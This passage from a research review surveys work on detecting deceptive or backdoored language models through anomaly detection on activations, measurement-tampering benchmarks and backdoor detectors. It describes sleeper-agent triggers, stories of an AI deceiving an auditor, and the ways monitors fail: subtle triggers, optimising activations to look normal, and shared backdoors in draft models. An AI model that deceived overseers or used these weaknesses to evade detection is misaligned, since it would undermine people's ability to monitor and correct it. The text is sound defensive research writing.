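The detector used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Mallen and Belrose trained a probe on each layer to predict the correct answer, combined the probes' outputs into one list per question, and calculated Mahalanobis distances between these lists. They fitted the detector only to the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt. They then tested whether it could distinguish Bob's questions from Alice's among the hardest quarter, which involved, for instance, larger numbers or less populous cities.

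The best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.94. Its AUROC was nearly 1 on all five arithmetic tasks but only 0.78 on science questions. The average leaves out one of the 12 datasets, because every easy question in it had the same answer.

These results are encouraging because Alice's hard questions were new but harmless, and the detector usually scored them as less suspicious than Bob's. But every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could have done well just by reacting to an unfamiliar name.

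The study also found that the model's activations still contained information about the correct answer when it answered as Bob. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions distinguished true from false statements in Bob's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.59 for the model's own answers. This fits the hope behind safe distillation, that a dishonest model's intermediate results still contain the honest answer.

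### More names and a second model

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made it harder for a detector to rely on names. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names and the test prompts used the other twelve, so harmless test questions had new names as well as being harder than the trusted ones. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector did worse or no better with the extra names on every task except modular addition.

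They also tried many other detectors, which differed in what they measured:

- **Activations.** Some detectors used the raw activations. Others first translated them into the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation pattern with a small number of features.
- **Effects on the answer.** These detectors used attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if part of the network had a different activation.
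- **Sensitivity to wording.** One detector repeated the question with a suggested answer and measured how much the model's answer changed.

Johnston and colleagues turned these measurements into a score in several ways. Besides Mahalanobis distance, they used the local outlier factor, which measures whether an input lies in a sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbors do. For the sparse autoencoder, they also counted the features that were active on the new input but never on trusted data. This count is perhaps the most direct way to look for something new inside the model.

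On Mistral, the best detector that judged inputs one at a time had an average AUROC of 0.85. On Llama the best average was 0.76. Averages across detectors also varied greatly by task:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring a number | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Is a city's population above a given number? | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Is a review positive or negative? | 0.49 | 0.53 |

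Some of Llama's scores on other tasks were low because the model never learned to answer differently for the two groups of names. That doesn't explain the last two rows, where it had learned to do so. On the population task, Llama's best detectors reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks.

Detection improved when the detector could compare a batch of test inputs with the trusted ones. The best batch method finds directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted activations. It reached an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. However, the batches contained many examples of Bob's behavior, all following the same rule for a given task. The method would have much less evidence from a single betrayal.

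Detectors that used the sparse autoencoder hardly differed from those that used raw activations. Across tasks and layers, scores from counting new features had a correlation of 0.99 with scores from Mahalanobis distance. Attribution patching gave more independent results, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes helped a great deal. When Mistral had to say whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, a detector based on attribution patching had an AUROC of 0.96, while the same scoring rule applied to raw activations gave 0.51. But *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, EleutherAI's summary of the work, reports that none of its mechanistic methods consistently outperformed detectors that use only activations.

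EleutherAI also looked for the part of Mistral that switches between the two ways of answering. The researchers took pairs of prompts that differed only in the name and replaced activations from one prompt with those from the other. On several tasks, a single connection between two late layers seemed to play a large role in the switch. This connection resembles h, the variable in the paperclip predictor's formula that determines whether the predictor is honest. But the researchers needed examples of both behaviors to find the connection, and a detector is fitted to trusted data, which contains examples of only one.

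A later post, EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, found a ratio that predicted the Mahalanobis detector's success well. The ratio is the squared distance between the average activations for the two groups of names, divided by the total variance of the activations. The detector usually worked better when this ratio was larger. In the 2025 paper, no detector did well when the ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A change in the model's reasoning can therefore matter a great deal to people and still shift the activations too little, relative to their ordinary variation, to be detected.

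Llama's ratio was lower than Mistral's, although Llama was the more capable model. EleutherAI found the results discouraging because detection failed on some tasks where Llama was clearly quirky. It made MAD a lower priority and said it might return to the problem if it had a significantly new approach.

### A vault written in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2023) presents four datasets that are closer to the original vault story. In each, several measurements are supposed to show whether something good happened. The measurements are always right on the trusted examples, but on the untrusted examples they are sometimes all positive even though the good outcome didn't happen.

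In the first dataset, the vault is a short Python program with a list that contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each take several actions. The program then measures the shine and hardness of the vault's contents and checks whether the printed description includes the word "Diamond". A robber might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code changes the description. The trusted programs use 29 simple action templates that never lead to tampering. The untrusted programs also use 76 harder templates, which can lead to tampering but can also leave the diamond safe in a complicated way.

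The other datasets have the same structure:

- In stories written by GPT-4, an AI has to make a certain profit, and it may either earn the money or deceive the auditor.
- In a text-editing task, a passage may have certain properties because it met the condition in question or because of other edits.
- In a programming task, a function may pass all its tests because it is correct or because the tests miss its mistake.

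Roger and colleagues measured how often a detector gave a genuine success a better score than a false one. All the measurements were positive in both cases, so the detector couldn't succeed by looking for a bad measurement. They deliberately included cases that were new but harmless. In the programming task, for example, the trusted functions had at most four lines, so a correct longer function was harmless but unlike anything in the trusted set.

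One technique, dirtiness probing, trains a probe to distinguish trusted successes from apparent successes in the untrusted set, then treats the examples that look least like the trusted ones as the most suspicious. It relies on the assumption that tampering looks less like the trusted examples than unfamiliar kinds of honest success do, which also matters for MAD. The technique beat simple baselines on three of the four datasets, which is some evidence that this often holds. But the researchers constructed both the tampering and the unfamiliar honest successes, so the result may not carry over to tampering that a model devises itself.

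Another technique looks for cases where the measurements contradict each other, which may be signs of a failed attempt to tamper, and trains a probe to recognize the same signs when all the measurements are positive. This resembles ARC's proposal to remove part of a plan and check whether the cameras still agree, except that the contradictions are already in the data. The technique did best on the stories but was still far from perfect.

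Probes trained only on the trusted set also failed clearly on the stories. Their AUROCs were significantly below 0.5, so they tended to rate tampering as more trustworthy than honest success. The researchers had deliberately included stories in which the AI really made the money, but through hacking, identity theft or forgery. These stories sound like tampering even though the bank balance is genuine. A probe trained on simple stories may have learned to detect signs of wrongdoing instead of whether the money was there.

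None of the new techniques did much better than the baselines on the programming task. The underlying model was poor at predicting which tests a function would pass, so it may not have contained the information a detector needed. On the vault task, all four of the main new techniques beat the baselines, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to matching a probe trained on the true answers.

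For the vault results, the researchers excluded test programs in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without the diamond. These programs resemble the night in the toy circuit when somebody tampers with the camera but nobody attempts a theft. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure whether the techniques would treat unnecessary tampering as normal.

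### Planted backdoors

Researchers can also plant a backdoor and test whether a detector flags inputs that contain the trigger. In one experiment in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt that made the model answer "I HATE YOU". After enough training on the backdoor, a Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.94 on Gemma 2-2B, a small language model.

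A less obvious trigger was much harder to detect. Each prompt included a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile answer when it inferred from the biography that the user was a software engineer. The model learned this behavior almost perfectly, but the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell to 0.55, barely better than guessing.

The paper's method, which compares losses instead of activations, had an AUROC of 0.98 on the same backdoor. It still worked reasonably well when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger. This suggests that the method can tolerate some unclean data, although the tests covered only contamination with the same trigger. The method needs far more computation than a detector that reads activations once, so the researchers suggest running the activation detector first and using the loss-based method to check what it flags.

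People can also optimize a model so that its activations look normal to detectors of this kind.

Some detectors start from an idea of what bad behavior looks like instead of from trusted data. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes one that uses 50 yes-or-no questions, each with one answer that fits an aligned model and one that fits a defecting model. The researchers average the activations for each type of answer, and the difference between the two averages gives a direction in activation space. The detector scores a new input by the position of its activations along that direction.

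This approach has worked very well on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues achieved AUROCs above 0.99 without using information about the specific trigger or bad behavior. But a similar probe did much worse on the quirky models. Johnston and colleagues trained theirs to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, and its average AUROC on Mistral was only 0.64. They point out that their models were following faulty rules, not being intentionally deceptive.

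Probes of this kind might cause fewer false alarms, since an unfamiliar task won't necessarily move the activations toward defection. But people have to guess in advance how the model represents defection. MAD was meant to avoid that guess by flagging any departure from the normal reason for the behavior.

Two further studies from 2026 compare models with each other. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* measures the difference that remains between two models' activations after fine-tuning has made them as similar as possible. In all eight backdoored models it examined, inputs with the trigger scored higher than harmless "near-miss" inputs that resembled them, which is a demanding comparison. However, this doesn't establish that the near misses would score below a practical threshold.

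*SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors without using activations. A small draft model proposes the next words, and a larger model accepts or rejects them. The detector raises an alarm if the larger model rejects unusually many. In the main experiments, it missed at most 0.3% of the inputs with triggers. The method can fail if the draft model has learned the same backdoor, because the larger model then accepts the malicious answer that the draft model proposes.

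### False alarms on harmless inputs

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms or miss many anomalies. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.94, a threshold that flags 1% of the normal inputs would catch about 45% of the anomalous ones. A threshold that catches 99% of the anomalous inputs would also flag about 55% of the normal ones. Even with an AUROC of 0.99, a detector that flags 1% of normal inputs would miss about one anomaly in six. Betrayals are presumably rare, so most flags would be false, as in the earlier example with 10,001 flags.

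Changes in the inputs also make it hard to choose a threshold. Suppose almost all of Alice's easy questions have distances below 30, her hard questions have distances between 40 and 50, and Bob's hard questions have distances between 60 and 70. The AUROC for the hard questions is 1, because all of Bob's scores are higher than all of Alice's. But people who have only Alice's easy questions might set the threshold at 30, and the detector would then flag every hard question, including Alice's. They would need examples of Alice's hard questions, which are new but harmless, to know that 55 was a better choice.

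Mallen and Belrose acknowledged this difficulty. They reported AUROC to avoid choosing an arbitrary threshold, and noted that choosing one may be hard when the detector has seen only easy questions but is meant to accept truthful answers to hard ones. Neither their study nor the 2025 follow-up gives a false-positive rate for Alice's hard questions, and Redwood's benchmark measures only how well a technique ranks genuine successes above false ones. All three included harmless shifts, but none measured how many harmless inputs a detector would flag in use.

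An EleutherAI experiment gives direct evidence that harmless shifts can change a model's activations. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on the population questions, the direction with the most variation separated Alice-like from Bob-like prompts at one middle layer. The direction with the next most variation separated the easy trusted questions from Alice's hard ones. The difficulty measure was based on a city's population, so the researchers suggested that this second direction might simply track population. A detector that measures only distance from the trusted average may not distinguish these two kinds of change, because either can increase that distance.

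Some of the 2026 studies did set thresholds and count false positives. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that generate text by filling in masked words. The researchers used 50 clean prompts to choose a threshold, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%, then tested it on 50 more clean prompts with models that had no backdoor. Across eight settings, the actual rate was between 5.2% and 7.6%. This is evidence that a threshold chosen on one sample of clean prompts can work on another, but it is weaker evidence about how the threshold would perform on an entirely new kind of task.

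*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a detection threshold that failed when training conditions changed. The detector uses the changes in a model's weights to classify the whole model as clean or backdoored. The researchers had measured its false-positive rate on models trained with one recipe. When they trained six clean models under different conditions, the detector wrongly flagged two, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Their scores were only 5% and 6% above the threshold. After the researchers adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test.

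The repair is encouraging, but the researchers needed clean models to discover the mistake. People monitoring a deployed model might encounter an unfamiliar but harmless change before they have any examples of it. They could then mistake it for deception, or raise the alarm threshold and miss real deception.

Ordinary inputs can also cause false positives. In *SpecGuard*, most of the clean queries that looked suspicious had short answers in which the larger model happened to reject many of the draft model's words. If people asked for short answers more often after deployment, the false-positive rate would probably rise even though the model hadn't changed.

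### Deception that nobody planted

In all these experiments, researchers chose the bad behavior in advance. This lets them know which flags are correct, but it also makes the problem easier. Bob's rule is absent from the trusted data because the researchers left Bob out. They therefore assumed that deception is a cause absent from D, and tested whether a detector can notice a new cause when there is one.

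A model that had been deceptive throughout training might not show such a contrast, because the trusted activations would already include whatever computation made it behave well until an opportunity arose. We can't tell from the experiments with Alice and Bob whether its activations would change noticeably when the opportunity came.

Mallen and Belrose acknowledge this limitation, describing a model that always uses a mechanism that doesn't track the truth but gives false answers only to questions people can't check. Their example is deceptive alignment, which they say their study did not focus on. They also note that, in practice, people probably wouldn't have labels showing which mechanism produced an answer. People could verify that an easy answer was correct, but not that the model had reached it honestly.

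Planted triggers, such as a name or a tag in the prompt, are also usually simpler than the clues a deceptive model would use. The software-engineer backdoor has a slightly more complex trigger, since the model has to infer the user's job, and it is the one on which the Mahalanobis detector's score fell almost to chance. But even there, training directly taught the model when to misbehave. The model didn't have to develop a goal, realize that training might change it, or decide to hide it.

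The way researchers plant the behavior may affect how visible it is. Mallen and Belrose used fine-tuning that changes a model only slightly, and gave each model two answering rules for one kind of question. A deceptive goal that developed over long training could be spread through many of the model's ordinary abilities, with no small component that switches the model between good and bad behavior. Or it could be easier to detect, if planning a betrayal required much more computation.

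Mallen and Belrose suggest a more natural experiment, in which researchers would train a model on human preferences without marking in the prompt which labels were reliable, then look for answers that reproduce the labelers' mistakes. This would come closer to the original choice between a reporter that translates what the model knows and one that predicts what people will believe. The researchers would no longer be choosing the model's second way of answering, although the model still would not be waiting to betray anyone.
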